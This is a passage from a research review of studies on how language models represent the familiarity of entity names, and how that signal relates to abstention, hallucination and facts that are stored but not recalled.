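The comparison between obscure and invented names is a better test. Brzezinka chose people and places so obscure that the models could hardly have described them. If the signal depended only on having facts to recall, it should separate obscure from invented names with an AUROC near 0.5, which is chance. The measures of concentration reached 0.70 to 0.82, and a trained probe reached 0.82 to 0.91.

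One possible explanation is that the models had seen some of the obscure names and retained a trace of them, which would be familiarity without attributes. Brzezinka leans towards another explanation, that invented names differ slightly from real ones in spelling or structure. Name length can't account for much of the difference, since token count alone gave an AUROC of 0.52 or 0.64, depending on the tokenizer. But someone who makes up Polish names may combine sounds or name parts in ways that are rare in real names.

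The lower figures may also be partly due to chance. Brzezinka reports the best result from any layer, which raises the score of even a useless measure. When the labels in the famous-versus-invented comparison were shuffled at random, this procedure gave an AUROC of about 0.70 or more in one run out of twenty. So the 0.70 for obscure and invented names in the smallest model is unconvincing, though the figures for the two largest models are harder to dismiss.

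Comparing famous names with obscure ones avoids the problem of spelling, because both are real. The signal separates them almost perfectly, so it isn't just detecting made-up words. But the models also know far more about famous people. Comparing obscure names with invented ones avoids that difference, though the invented names may look different from the real ones.

### Grades of popularity

A second preprint, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), uses a scale instead of the three groups. Brzezinka divided 1,200 real Polish names into ten equal groups by how often their Polish Wikipedia pages were viewed, and added 240 invented names of similar length. The study covered twelve models from four families: Bielik and PLLuM, which are trained heavily on Polish, and Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, which are general multilingual models.

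For each model, Brzezinka trained a probe to separate the three most viewed groups of names from the invented names, then checked whether the probe's score rose with page views across all the real names. Brzezinka also tested a related probe on separating real from invented names held out of training. The table gives the results for the largest model in each family, along with the share of that model's answers about the most viewed tenth of names that were correct.

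| Model | Correlation of score with page views | Correct answers, most viewed tenth | Real vs invented (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.57 | 68% | 0.93 |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.28 | 43% | 0.90 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.09 | 25% of those it answered | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.11 | 16% | 0.86 |

In Bielik-11B, the score rose across the whole range of popularity, and so did the share of correct answers, from 6% for the least viewed tenth of names to 68% for the most viewed tenth. This supports the idea that the signal is graded, as familiarity is in people. The score is still only correlated with knowledge, because people and places with more page views usually have more written about them, which gives a model more chances to learn both the name and the facts.

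Some evidence suggests that exposure itself makes the signal more graded. Two of the PLLuM models are existing models trained further on Polish text. After this training, the correlation between the score and page views rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in the model based on Mistral NeMo, and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the one based on Llama 3.1 8B. Each model's size and design stayed the same, so neither can explain the increase. But the extra text presumably taught the models facts as well as names.

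The result for Qwen3-14B is the most relevant to claim A. The probe separated real names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.859, although Qwen gave correct answers on a majority of its five attempts for only 7 of the 240 real names in the test. Those seven names can't have produced the result by themselves. If they had always scored above the invented names while the other 233 were at chance, the AUROC would have been

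(7/240) × 1 + (233/240) × 0.5 = 0.515

Even if the seven had perfect scores, the other 233 would need an AUROC of about 0.85 for the total to reach 0.859. So Qwen's activations distinguished invented names from real ones even when its answers about the real ones were mostly wrong. The same calculation for PLLuM-12B, which was mostly correct on 25 of the 240, gives an AUROC of at least 0.89 for the rest.

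### Could the probe be reading the spelling?

The main objection is that a probe could tell many of the real names from the invented ones even if the model had never encountered any of them. Brzezinka trained simple classifiers on the letters of the names alone, and the best had an AUROC of 0.786, so spelling carries a lot of information about which names are invented. Brzezinka replies that the probes beat this score by 0.07 to 0.15 in all four models, so the spelling cues the classifier used can't explain the whole result.

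That reply is reasonable but not conclusive. A classifier trained on a few hundred names may miss patterns that a language model has learned from a vast amount of text. Someone who has lived in Poland for years can often tell that a surname sounds wrong, even if they have never met anyone with a similar one, and a language model might do the same. Qwen, which has the most striking mismatch between its signal and its answers, also has the smallest margin over the classifier.

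Qwen's score is also almost unrelated to page views. If the score reflected how often each name appeared in training, it should be higher for national celebrities than for people whose pages hardly anyone reads. One would expect a flat score if the probe were using spelling. But it could also mean that the Polish Wikipedia is a poor guide to Qwen's training data, or that Qwen's activations distinguish known names from unknown ones without encoding how well known each name is.

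The judge marked an answer incorrect if it gave the right profession but the wrong achievement, so Qwen may have recalled some facts even though its answers were "mostly wrong." A second judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with the first on about 90% of a sample of 960 answers across the four models. This suggests that the grades are fairly consistent, but both judges used the same strict standard. To show that a model can recognize an entity without recalling any of its attributes, researchers would need to grade each fact separately.

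Qwen's result is nevertheless the best evidence for claim A among these studies, because it concerns names that the model could rarely describe correctly. Brzezinka makes the similar but more cautious point that a model may register that an entity exists without having any usable facts about it. Both studies are single-author preprints, and the case for recognition without attributes would be much stronger if another group obtained the same result with better controls.

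As one such control, Brzezinka suggests using people and places that became known only after a model's training ended. Their names are real, so they should look natural, but they can't have appeared in the training data as known entities. Ferrando and colleagues used this idea in their test with new songs. The missing comparison is between such names and obscure ones that did appear in training. Both groups of names would be real, and the model would have learned almost nothing about the people and places in either, so a difference in its activations would be good evidence of familiarity without attributes.

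### Signals of recall and signals of truth

A familiarity signal might still help predict errors, even if it is not separate from recall. How much it helps depends on why the model is wrong. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes unassociated errors from associated ones. An unassociated error is a guess. For example, a model that has no information about Brenda Johnston may answer that she was born in Portland. An associated error reflects a link in the training text. If the model answers that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it is probably because his name and that city often appear together there.

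To sort the errors, the researchers blocked attention from the name to the end of the prompt and measured how much this changed the model's prediction. If the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, they classified the error as associated. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

Cheang and colleagues then trained probes on the activations at the last token of the name. For LLaMA, the probes separated correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.91, but they separated correct answers from associated errors with an AUROC of only 0.65. For Mistral-7B, the AUROCs were 0.81 and 0.57. Probes at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, did only slightly better on associated errors (0.69 for LLaMA and 0.63 for Mistral). They conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it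 is drawing on stored associations, rather than whether its answer is true.

Part of the contrast follows from how they sorted the errors. They selected associated errors for depending heavily on the name, as correct answers tend to, so the two were bound to look alike in some respects. The threshold was also rather strict. An error counted as unassociated if it depended on the name somewhat less than the average correct answer did, and many correct answers would fail the same test. But they sorted the errors by the effect of blocking attention, while the probe reads the name's own activations, so its result doesn't simply repeat the definition.

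Associated errors show that a model can treat a name as known and still get the requested fact wrong. They are weaker evidence for claim A in its full form, because a model that associates Obama with Chicago has stored something true about him. It recalls a related city and gives that instead of the correct answer. The Israeli participants who couldn't say which state Yale is in made a similar mistake when they named a different state.

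Associated errors are also more common among popular names. In the least popular of three groups, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. In the most popular group, the figures were 34% and 14%, and the other 52% of answers were correct. Associated errors thus made up about 29% of all errors in the most popular group, compared with about 1% in the least popular. The model put most of its probability on a few possible answers when it was correct or made an associated error, and spread it more widely when it made an unassociated error. This gives some support to the idea that familiar names lead to confident mistakes. It doesn't test whether familiar names make a model more likely to answer, because the prompts were unfinished sentences and the model had to complete every one.

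Brzezinka's first study had a similar result for famous athletes. Probes that distinguished famous names from invented ones almost perfectly did not reliably predict which famous athletes a model would get wrong. In the eight comparisons with enough right and wrong answers, their AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.93, and several results were no better than the study's estimate of chance. Because the study used only 42 names, this doesn't rule out a weak signal of correctness.

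Ferrando and colleagues found a different latent, in the chat version of an older Gemma model, that partly separates correct answers from wrong ones. Read just before the answer, it had an AUROC of 0.73. The latent also activates on ordinary text about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is under investigation. It might therefore represent uncertainty about a particular answer, which a signal at the name can't do because the model hasn't yet processed the rest of the question. But they didn't divide the wrong answers into the kinds that Cheang and colleagues describe. If most were guesses about unknown people, films and songs, the latent could still be responding mainly to unfamiliarity.

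None of these studies varied a model's exposure to a name separately from the number of facts it could learn about that name. They compared names that differ in both, or compared names by what the model already knew about them, so they couldn't show the kind of reversal that would rule out a single underlying strength. Researchers could look for such a reversal by training a small model on text they wrote themselves, in which some names occur often with few facts and others occur rarely with several.

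## Changing a model's familiarity signal and observing its answers

Jacoby made names more familiar by having people read them before the fame test. With a language model, researchers can leave the name as it is and change the activations that mark it as known. If the model then answers questions it would otherwise have declined, or declines ones it would have answered, the change must be the cause. Researchers can use this method to test claim B directly, that recognition influences whether the model answers, and also to test claim C, that a familiar name combined with failed recall produces confident wrong answers.

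### Steering the known- and unknown-entity latents

Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 model 100 questions about entities it didn't know. They counted an answer as an abstention if it contained a stock phrase such as "I don't have access to real-time information". They then repeated the questions while adding the direction of one latent to the residual stream at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message.

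The model abstained almost every time when the researchers added the unknown-entity latent. Adding the known-entity latent reduced abstention only slightly. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but invented an answer when the researchers added the known-entity latent. This is only one example, though, and adding the equivalent latent in Llama 3.1 8B didn't reduce abstention at all. The experiment therefore supports claim B much better than claim C.

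Ferrando and colleagues also edited the weights of the Gemma model so that no part of it could write along the unknown-entity direction. The edited model declined to answer much less often. This is better evidence that the model normally depends on the direction, because the edit removes a signal instead of adding a large one.

The researchers set the steering strength α between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the residual vector. They also showed how the model's answer changed with strength when asked where Leo Barnhorst, a player it doesn't know, was born. Without steering, the model answered Berlin. At a strength of 200 it said it had no access to such information, but at 500 it called him a professional soccer player, and at 800 it started calling him Leo Barnhart.

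Steering affects recall as well as recognition. The attention heads that extract attributes from a name attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity latent reduces their attention to the name, even when the model knows the entity, and adding the known-entity latent increases it. So the unknown-entity latent may make the model abstain partly by impairing its retrieval of facts about the entity.

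### Values that the model normally reaches

Strong steering might change a model's answers through a mechanism that the model never uses on its own. To test this, Che and Li first repeated the original steering at a strength of 400, which raised abstention on 400 questions about unknown entities from 33% to 79%. They then changed the unknown-entity latent only at the last token of the name. Setting it near the top of its natural range raised abstention by 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). Setting it to the much higher value that the original steering produces raised abstention by 12 points. Most of the original effect therefore seems to require both a value above the latent's natural range and edits at several tokens.

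In another test, Che and Li matched questions about known entities with similar questions about unknown ones and exchanged the value of the signal between them. If the signal explains why the model abstains more on unknown names, a known name with an unknown name's value should produce more abstention:

share of the gap reproduced = rise in abstention on known names / normal gap between unknown and known names

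The reverse exchange shows how much of the gap disappears when an unknown name gets a known name's value. Besides the two latents, Che and Li tested a simpler direction in each of two models. This direction is the difference between the average activations for known and unknown names.

| Signal exchanged | Share of the gap reproduced | Share of the gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, unknown-entity latent | 12% | 7% |
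| Gemma 2 2B, known-entity latent | 5% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 2B, average difference | 27% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, average difference | 89% | 7% |

None of the four effects for the latents was clearly different from zero. The simpler directions had larger effects, with opposite patterns in the two models. In Llama, abstention rates for known and unknown names normally differed by 45 points. Giving known names the unknown value raised abstention by about 40 points, while giving unknown names the known value lowered it by only about 3. Perhaps Llama carries the same information in several places, so removing one copy makes little difference. In Gemma, abstention may depend on several signals at once, so removing one often prevents it but adding one rarely causes it.

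These results don't contradict those of the weight edit, because that edit removed a direction from the whole model. Che and Li showed how much the extent of removal matters, using a direction that controls whether a model refuses instructions. Removing it at one token lowered refusals by 5 points, while removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45.

Che and Li also tested whether the known-entity latent helps recall. They asked 500 pairs of questions, each pair using a common and a rare name for the same thing, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the more familiar, common name. Copying all the activations at the end of the common name into the rare-name question gave nearly the same gain (10.6 points), while copying only the known-entity latent made no difference (−0.2 points). At its natural values, this latent seems to indicate that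 a name is familiar without helping the model retrieve anything about it. That fits claim A, but it makes the latent unlikely to be the main cause of either recall or abstention.

### Abstaining by default

Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku and proposed a fuller account of how familiarity affects abstention. They used attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly each active feature affects the others and the model's next word. In one test, they asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name was unfamiliar to the model, which replied that it could find no definitive record of him. When they instead gave it an unfinished sentence about Batkin without the usual chat format, it completed the sentence with "Pickleball". The model's later training had evidently taught it to abstain in conversation.

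In the graph for the chat question, features related to sports push the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them, and the model apologizes. Features that respond to the chat format activate the "can't answer" group, which suggests that the model is inclined not to answer at the start of any conversation, whatever the question. A group of "unknown name" features strengthens this tendency and also seems to be active by default when a name appears.

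Michael Jordan's name activates features that represent known entities and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball".

The circuit resembles the first, quick stage of Glucksberg and McCloskey's model of "don't know" answers. In their model, people still check what they have found before they answer, but in the circuit, recognizing the name removes the main obstacle to answering.

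Lindsey and colleagues tested parts of this account by changing the activity of the model's features. When they boosted the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave replies like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". However, boosting the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question was not enough to make the model abstain. The interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism, and Che and Li's results for Gemma are a reason for the same caution.

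### The paper that Karpathy didn't write

The question about Andrej Karpathy is the closest these studies come to a natural case of familiarity without recall. The model wrongly credited him with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

None of the known-answer features from the Jordan question were active for Batson, but several were active for Karpathy, along with known-entity features. Lindsey and colleagues changed the activity of these features while keeping both names the same. When they suppressed the features on the Karpathy question, the "can't answer" features became more active, and with enough suppression the model abstained instead of inventing an answer. When they activated the known-answer features on the Batson question, the model invented an answer instead of abstaining.

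This is good evidence for claim C in one case, but it suggests changing the claim. The known-entity and known-answer features were only weakly active for Karpathy compared with Jordan, and the model still answered. Recognition may only have to be strong enough to overcome the model's default of not answering for it to produce a confident wrong answer.

The model apparently recalled Karpathy's field as well as finding his name familiar, since he is known for work on deep learning and it chose a famous deep learning paper. It was more like the people in Young, Hay and Ellis's diary study who knew someone's occupation but not their name than like the passenger on the bus. Familiarity can explain why the model answered at all, and its knowledge of his field explains why it gave that title.

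The Karpathy graph shows the effect of recognizing the name, but it doesn't show any check on the title like the "feeling of rightness" in Gilboa's account of confabulation. Such a check could exist, because the graphs capture only part of what the model computes. The example also can't show how often familiar names lead to invented papers, or whether the model could have produced a correct title if asked a different question.

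### A dose-response test in Gemma 4

Brzezinka measured these effects on a larger set of names, using Gemma-4-12B and the famous, obscure and invented athletes from the first Bielik study. The familiarity direction, d, was the average activation for famous names minus the average for the other two groups, taken at layer 30 and scaled to a length of 1. Brzezinka added it to the activations, x, in this form:

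x + α · rms(x) · d

Here rms(x) is the length of x divided by the square root of its number of dimensions, 3,840, so a dose of α = 24 adds a vector about 39% as long as x. This is a far smaller change than in the Gemma 2 experiments. Positive doses make a name more "familiar" and negative doses make it less so.

| Athletes | Abstention without steering | At α = +8 | At α = −24 |
|---|---|---|---|
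| Famous | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Obscure | 81% | 0% | not reported |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | not reported |

Across 13 doses of the direction, the model abstained steadily more often on famous athletes as the dose became more negative. As the dose became more positive, abstention on the obscure and invented athletes together fell from 73% to zero, and the share of coherent answers about these athletes rose from 27% to 100%. The model wrote fluent biographies of people it had previously declined to describe. The coherence measure doesn't check whether the biographies are true, but any biography of an invented athlete must be false.

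This experiment comes closer to testing claim C than a comparison of famous and obscure people, who differ in how much the model knows about them. The experiment changed neither the names nor whatever the model had stored about them.

The study has several weaknesses, most of which Brzezinka points out. With 42 names in each group, the percentages are imprecise. For example, the 95% interval for abstention on famous athletes without steering runs from 14% to 39%. Brzezinka steered one model in one domain, and tested the direction on the same names used to calculate it. A direction calculated from some of the names separated the others about equally well, but Brzezinka didn't repeat the steering on new names. The obscure and invented names also formed a single group, so the direction may partly reflect popularity or spelling.

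The most serious problem is probably that Brzezinka added the direction to every token, including those of the answer as the model wrote it. This may have changed how the model continued a sentence about an athlete, as well as whether it recognized the name at the start. The experiment shows that the direction can control abstention, but not that the model's own processing of the name normally does. A fairer test would change the signal only before the answer begins, keep it within the range of values that ordinary names produce, and use new names.

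Brzezinka also steered with random directions of the same strength. These never caused abstention, but at the highest strengths they turned all the answers into gibberish, so they are a weak comparison. The random directions show that the familiarity direction is unusual, though other meaningful directions might have the same effect.

### A separate direction for abstaining

Without steering, Gemma-4-12B tended to abstain on the famous athletes with the weakest familiarity signal. Among the obscure and invented athletes, the signal hardly predicted which ones it would abstain on (AUROC of about 0.6), but activations in the last layers before the answer did (AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98). The model also abstained more on obscure athletes than on invented ones. This is hard to explain if familiarity alone determines when it abstains, although the difference could be due to chance.

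To look for other possible factors, Brzezinka compared the unfamiliar names on which the model abstained with those it answered about. The average difference at layer 44 gives a second direction, which Brzezinka calls the refusal direction. It differs from the familiarity direction, as the cosine between the two is only −0.14 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation).

Steering against the later refusal direction halved abstention on unfamiliar names, from 73% to 36%. Steering along it raised abstention on these names by only 5 to 7 points, perhaps because abstention was already high, and had no effect on famous names. So unlike the familiarity direction, the refusal direction can't make the model abstain on famous athletes.

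*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) compared similar directions in four models and found a sharper split between detecting unknown entities and controlling answers. One direction separated invented entities from real ones perfectly but had little effect on whether the model refused to answer, and steering with it made fabrication worse. Another direction controlled refusals but detected invented entities only weakly. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.12 to 0.20. The familiarity direction in Gemma 4 had a much stronger effect on answers, so a signal that affects answers in one model may not do so in another.

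Abstention also depends on things other than familiarity. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) studied questions about a passage supplied with the prompt, where the model should abstain if the passage doesn't contain the answer, even if every name in it is familiar. Steering along a direction for unanswerable questions raised abstention to about 95% when the passage did contain the answer, and steering the other way lowered abstention to 19% when the passage didn't.

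### Models that never abstain

In the second Polish study, Brzezinka tested the largest model in each of four families on 240 real and 80 invented names, collecting five answers per name from each model. Gemma-4-12B abstained in 44% of its answers about real names and 62% of those about invented ones. Bielik-11B, PLLuM-12B and Qwen3-14B never abstained, even on the invented names.

Probes could separate real from invented names in all three of these models, so each had a familiarity signal. Bielik had the clearest signal of the four and still described every invented person and place. Further training on Polish text made PLLuM's signal track popularity more closely, but it didn't teach the model to abstain either.

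Even Gemma didn't apply its signal consistently. It abstained in 52% to 64% of its answers about real athletes, writers and musicians, but in only 3% of those about real cities, although the cities covered the same range of popularity. Brzezinka attributes this to a policy of caution about biographies. Gemma's remaining answers were still unreliable, and it was mostly correct on only 13 of the 149 real names it answered questions about.

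Brzezinka counted abstentions by searching for set phrases. This could miss unusual wording, but a second check by a language model agreed with the count for 99% of answers about real names. The prompts' wording may matter more, because every prompt asked for a one-sentence answer and none mentioned that the model could say "I don't know".

*TRAPSBench* (2026), a study of models that process video as well as text, shows that an internal signal may have almost no effect until the prompt makes abstaining a realistic option. Under the standard prompt, steering Qwen3-VL-8B towards abstention raised its abstention rate on a set of control questions from 0% to 1%. Under a prompt with added guidance, the same kind of steering raised the rate from 11% to 54%. The questions were about what a video showed, so this isn't a test of entity familiarity, and the effect of the prompt was specific to that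 family of models.

Claim B is therefore plausible for some models that have learned to abstain, but the evidence that familiarity has this effect at natural strengths is still mixed. The answering policy, which comes from training and the prompt, determines whether a model abstains at all, how familiar a name must be before it answers, and whether it treats people and cities the same way.

Claim C depends on that policy too. Haiku's invented paper fits the claim well, because the model abstained on a less familiar name, and on Karpathy once the researchers suppressed the familiarity features. Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen answered questions about familiar and unfamiliar names alike, so familiarity can't explain why they answered instead of abstaining. Always answering is enough to explain their errors on invented names.

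## Testing whether models store facts they fail to produce

Claim D is that when a language model gives a wrong answer about a real person or place, it sometimes still has the correct answer stored in its parameters. Researchers test this by changing the question, allowing the model more computation, or giving it part of the answer, then checking whether it produces the correct answer.

### Encoded facts and known facts

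For *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Nitay Calderon and colleagues built a test called WikiProfile from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia articles. Each fact links two things in the order the article mentions them, such as Oasis and the Boardwalk club, where the band played their first gig. The researchers name the band and ask for the venue in a direct question, and do the opposite in a reverse question.

To find out whether a model encodes a fact, the researchers show it the article up to the point where the answer would appear, typically about 100 words, and have it complete the sentence. In a second version, a direct question replaces the unfinished sentence. To find out whether the model knows the fact, they remove the article and ask four questions, two direct and two reverse, each pair in two wordings. The model answers everything eight times, and a grader (another language model) marks the answers.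 The score for each question is

g = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

A model encodes a fact if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks that use the article. It knows the fact if g is above 0.5 on all four questions.

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models. The strongest, which included Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 (both released in 2025), encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them without thinking. Thinking here means generating text to work through a question before answering it. Even with thinking, these models failed to recall 11–12%. Smaller models more often failed to encode the facts. The Gemma 3 model with one billion parameters failed to encode 85% of them, compared with 23% for the model with 27 billion.

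The definitions of encoding and recall create part of the gap between them. Suppose a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each of the six tasks, with or without the article. It would pass at least one of the two encoding tasks for 99% of facts (1 − 0.1²) but all four questions for only 66% (0.9⁴). It would seem unable to recall about a third of the facts it had encoded, although the article made no difference. Questions about the same fact aren't independent, so the definitions probably create a smaller gap than this. Even when the researchers counted only the direct questions, GPT-5 failed on about 17% of encoded facts.

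The same problem affects a comparison of well-known and obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least viewed fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least viewed. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store most obscure facts but have trouble recalling them. This may be right, but a stricter test of knowledge would widen even a small gap between the two groups.

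A model might also infer an answer from the article. The researchers tried to choose facts that nobody could guess from the text, but 100 words about a band's early days could still narrow down the likely venues.

### Reversed questions

Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse" in 2024. Models that learned "A is B" from their training text often couldn't name A when asked about B. WikiProfile shows a milder version of this in 12 of the 13 models. GPT-5, for example, recalled 83% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reversed ones.

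Reverse questions were no longer harder than direct ones when models had to choose the correct answer from four options. They were easier for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that models store the association in both directions but can't always use it in reverse.

However, a model could pass the multiple-choice test with an association that works in only one direction. When Oasis is among the options, the model can start from the band and check whether the Boardwalk fits, which is the direction it learned. The result still supports claim D, because the model must have stored the fact to do this. It also fits Tulving's view that retrieval depends on a suitable cue, since the venue is a poor cue for the band. The wording of the question seems to matter much less, as the researchers found no significant difference in 104 statistical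 comparisons between two wordings.

They suggest that models' success on these multiple-choice questions resembles the human feeling of knowing, since the models could recognize answers they couldn't produce. But WikiProfile includes only the last step of Hart's procedure, the multiple-choice test, and not the prediction that comes before it. It shows that models can recognize an answer they failed to recall, but not that they can predict whether they will recognize it.

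### What thinking recovers

By thinking, models designed for it recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but didn't know directly, compared with only 5–20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Thinking also helped most where recall was weakest. GPT-5, for example, gained 19 percentage points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, narrowing the gap from 9 points to 2.

Calderon and colleagues favor the explanation that thinking helps a model find a fact it has stored, much as people sometimes resolve a tip-of-the-tongue state by running through related ideas. They doubt that the models deduced the answers, since each fact needs only one step. For models designed to think, they also reject the explanation that thinking just makes answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right, because thinking made these models' repeated answers to the same question more consistently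 correct.

That would explain the large gain on reverse questions. A model asked who first played at the Boardwalk could list some bands from Manchester and check each one, turning a hard reverse question into several easy direct ones. But the contrast between encoded and unencoded facts is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that already passes three of the four questions about a fact needs only a small improvement to count as knowing it, and such facts are much more likely to be in the encoded group.

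### Supplying the first token

Sok and colleagues adapted experiments in which the first sound of a word helps people recall it. They started each model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue, testing 16 openly available models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. Their main results cover only answers of at least two tokens, since otherwise the cue would be the whole answer.

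On three sets of English questions, this one token corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, and 40–50% in all but the three weakest models. Starting the reply with a random token lowered accuracy, as did a plausible but wrong token in the models tested with one. The benefit therefore depends on which token the model receives, not just on having its reply started.

The first token also seems to be where many answers go wrong. Models were most uncertain at that point, and in all 16 models this uncertainty helped predict whether the answer would be wrong (AUROC about 0.6 to 0.85). For Llama 3.1 8B, supplying the first token alone corrected more errors than all longer fragments of the answer combined. This cue worked best when the model already ranked the correct token near the top. It corrected about two-thirds of errors where the correct token was the model's second to fifth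 choice, but under a third where that token ranked below the top thousand.

The first token may help a model guess an answer it hadn't stored, just as someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might guess Paris after learning that it starts with "P". Sok and colleagues therefore call errors that the cue corrects "cue-recoverable" and don't assume that the model had stored the answer. Some of the benefit probably comes from the information in the token, because the cue helped much less in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter, than in English.

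As one check, Sok and colleagues had the models reason about each question 16 times without a cue to see whether they could reach the same answers. Llama 3.1 8B was right at least once on 77% of the questions where the cue had corrected its error, compared with 59% of all the questions it originally got wrong. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 62% and 47%. The cue therefore tends to correct errors on facts that the model can reach in other ways. But 16 attempts give a model many chances to guess correctly, and the difference between the two groups is fairly modest.

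### The crossed-cue control

A better test compares the correct start of an answer with a wrong start that is equally informative. Suppose one question asks which city hosted the 1900 Olympics (Paris) and another asks about 1908 (London). The researchers begin the model's reply to each question once with "P" and once with "L". If the letter only narrows the choice of cities, the model should continue from either one with similar confidence. If the model has stored the fact that Paris hosted the 1900 Games, it should be more confident after "P" than after "L" on that question.

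Sok and colleagues measured confidence by entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on one continuation:

H = −Σ p log p

In a made-up example, the model continues "P" on the 1900 question with "aris" (90%) or "rague" (10%), for an entropy of 0.33. It continues "L" with "ondon" (60%) or "os Angeles" (40%), for an entropy of 0.67. The lower entropy means the model is more confident after "P", the correct first letter.

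It could still be that "P" is easier to continue whatever the question. The 1908 question controls for this, because there "L" is correct and "P" is wrong. A model that simply found "P" easier would favour the correct start on one question and the wrong start on the other, for a score of 50%. (The letters are a simplification. Most tokenizers store "Paris" as a single token, and the real test used longer answers.)

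The researchers paired questions with the same type of answer, such as a person or a date, and matched the probabilities the model had given the two starts. They also restricted the test to questions where the correct start wasn't among the model's likely choices, since a cue is most likely to work as a mere hint in those cases.

| Model | Questions | Correct start continued more confidently | Accuracy without a cue | Accuracy when confidence picks the start | Accuracy with the correct start |
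|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,332 | 67% | 15% | 25% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,485 | 65% | 27% | 30% | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2,845 | 64% | 12% | 25% | 31% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1,760 | 60% | 15% | 26% | 34% |

All four models favoured the correct start more often than chance, so the cue isn't working only as a hint, but the preference is modest. If a model always favoured a correct start it recognized and otherwise chose at random, a score of 67% would mean it recognized the start on about a third of the questions (2 × 0.67 − 1 = 0.34). Gemma's share would be a fifth. But a weak preference on many more questions would produce the same scores.

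The preference may also come from partial knowledge. A model that has learned only that an author is Polish might more easily continue a Polish-looking name. Matching the starts by type and probability reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

Recognizing a correct start didn't enable the models to find one. Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters for each answer. For two-thirds of the questions, at least one of the resulting answers was correct. But selecting among them by the model's own confidence improved accuracy little, because the model was usually more confident in its original wrong start.

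### The right start is not always enough

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue: Why LLMs Hallucinate Answers They Can Decode*, looked for the correct first token inside eight models of one to eight billion parameters. For a substantial share of errors, they could read it from the middle layers, where it scored higher than the first tokens of other answers to the same kind of question. The models nevertheless chose a different token. Their choice depends on a margin:

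margin = score of the correct token − score of its strongest competitor

When the researchers raised the correct token's support to a level typical of the model's successful answers, most models chose the right first token in the majority of their failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong. A correct first token in the middle layers therefore doesn't prove that the whole fact is there, because a model may have enough information to begin an answer but not to finish it.

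The same study has more direct evidence for claim D. For some facts, a model answered correctly with one prompt format and wrongly with another. Copying activations from the successful run into the failing one increased support for the correct answer, with activations from other facts used as a control. Wording made no significant difference on average in WikiProfile, but it can evidently determine whether a model produces a particular fact.

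### Answers that a model never generates

Cueing shows what a model can produce with help. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can also identify a correct answer that it practically never produces. They used three models of seven to nine billion parameters and about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, book authors, product makers and musicians' record labels. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing.

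They then ranked the answers in several ways. One used the probability that the model would generate each answer, and another used the probability it gave to "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. A third used a probe that read the model's activations after it had processed the question and the answer together. For each question, the quality of a ranking is

K = correctly ordered pairs / all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

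One test question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 76%. The researchers' example has two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Ranking answers by the model's probability of generating them put the correct answer first in three pairs. Asking the model to judge the answers did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight, even though "Volvo Buses" never appeared in the 1,000 samples.

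The model did generate "Volvo", but in more extreme cases it never generated the correct answer, although the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one. These cases made up 9% of all questions, or 7.2% under stricter conditions that also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1%. Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge and compare it with the tip-of-the-tongue state.

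The probe is given the answer, so like WikiProfile's multiple-choice questions, it tests recognition. "Volvo Buses" may lead the model to the B58 even if the B58 doesn't lead it to "Volvo Buses". The probe may also have responded to some difference in where the answers came from, because the researchers added the missing correct answers from a database, while the model generated the wrong ones. This is less likely because the researchers trained the probe mostly on answers that the models had generated. Adding some wrong answers from the same database would test this more directly.

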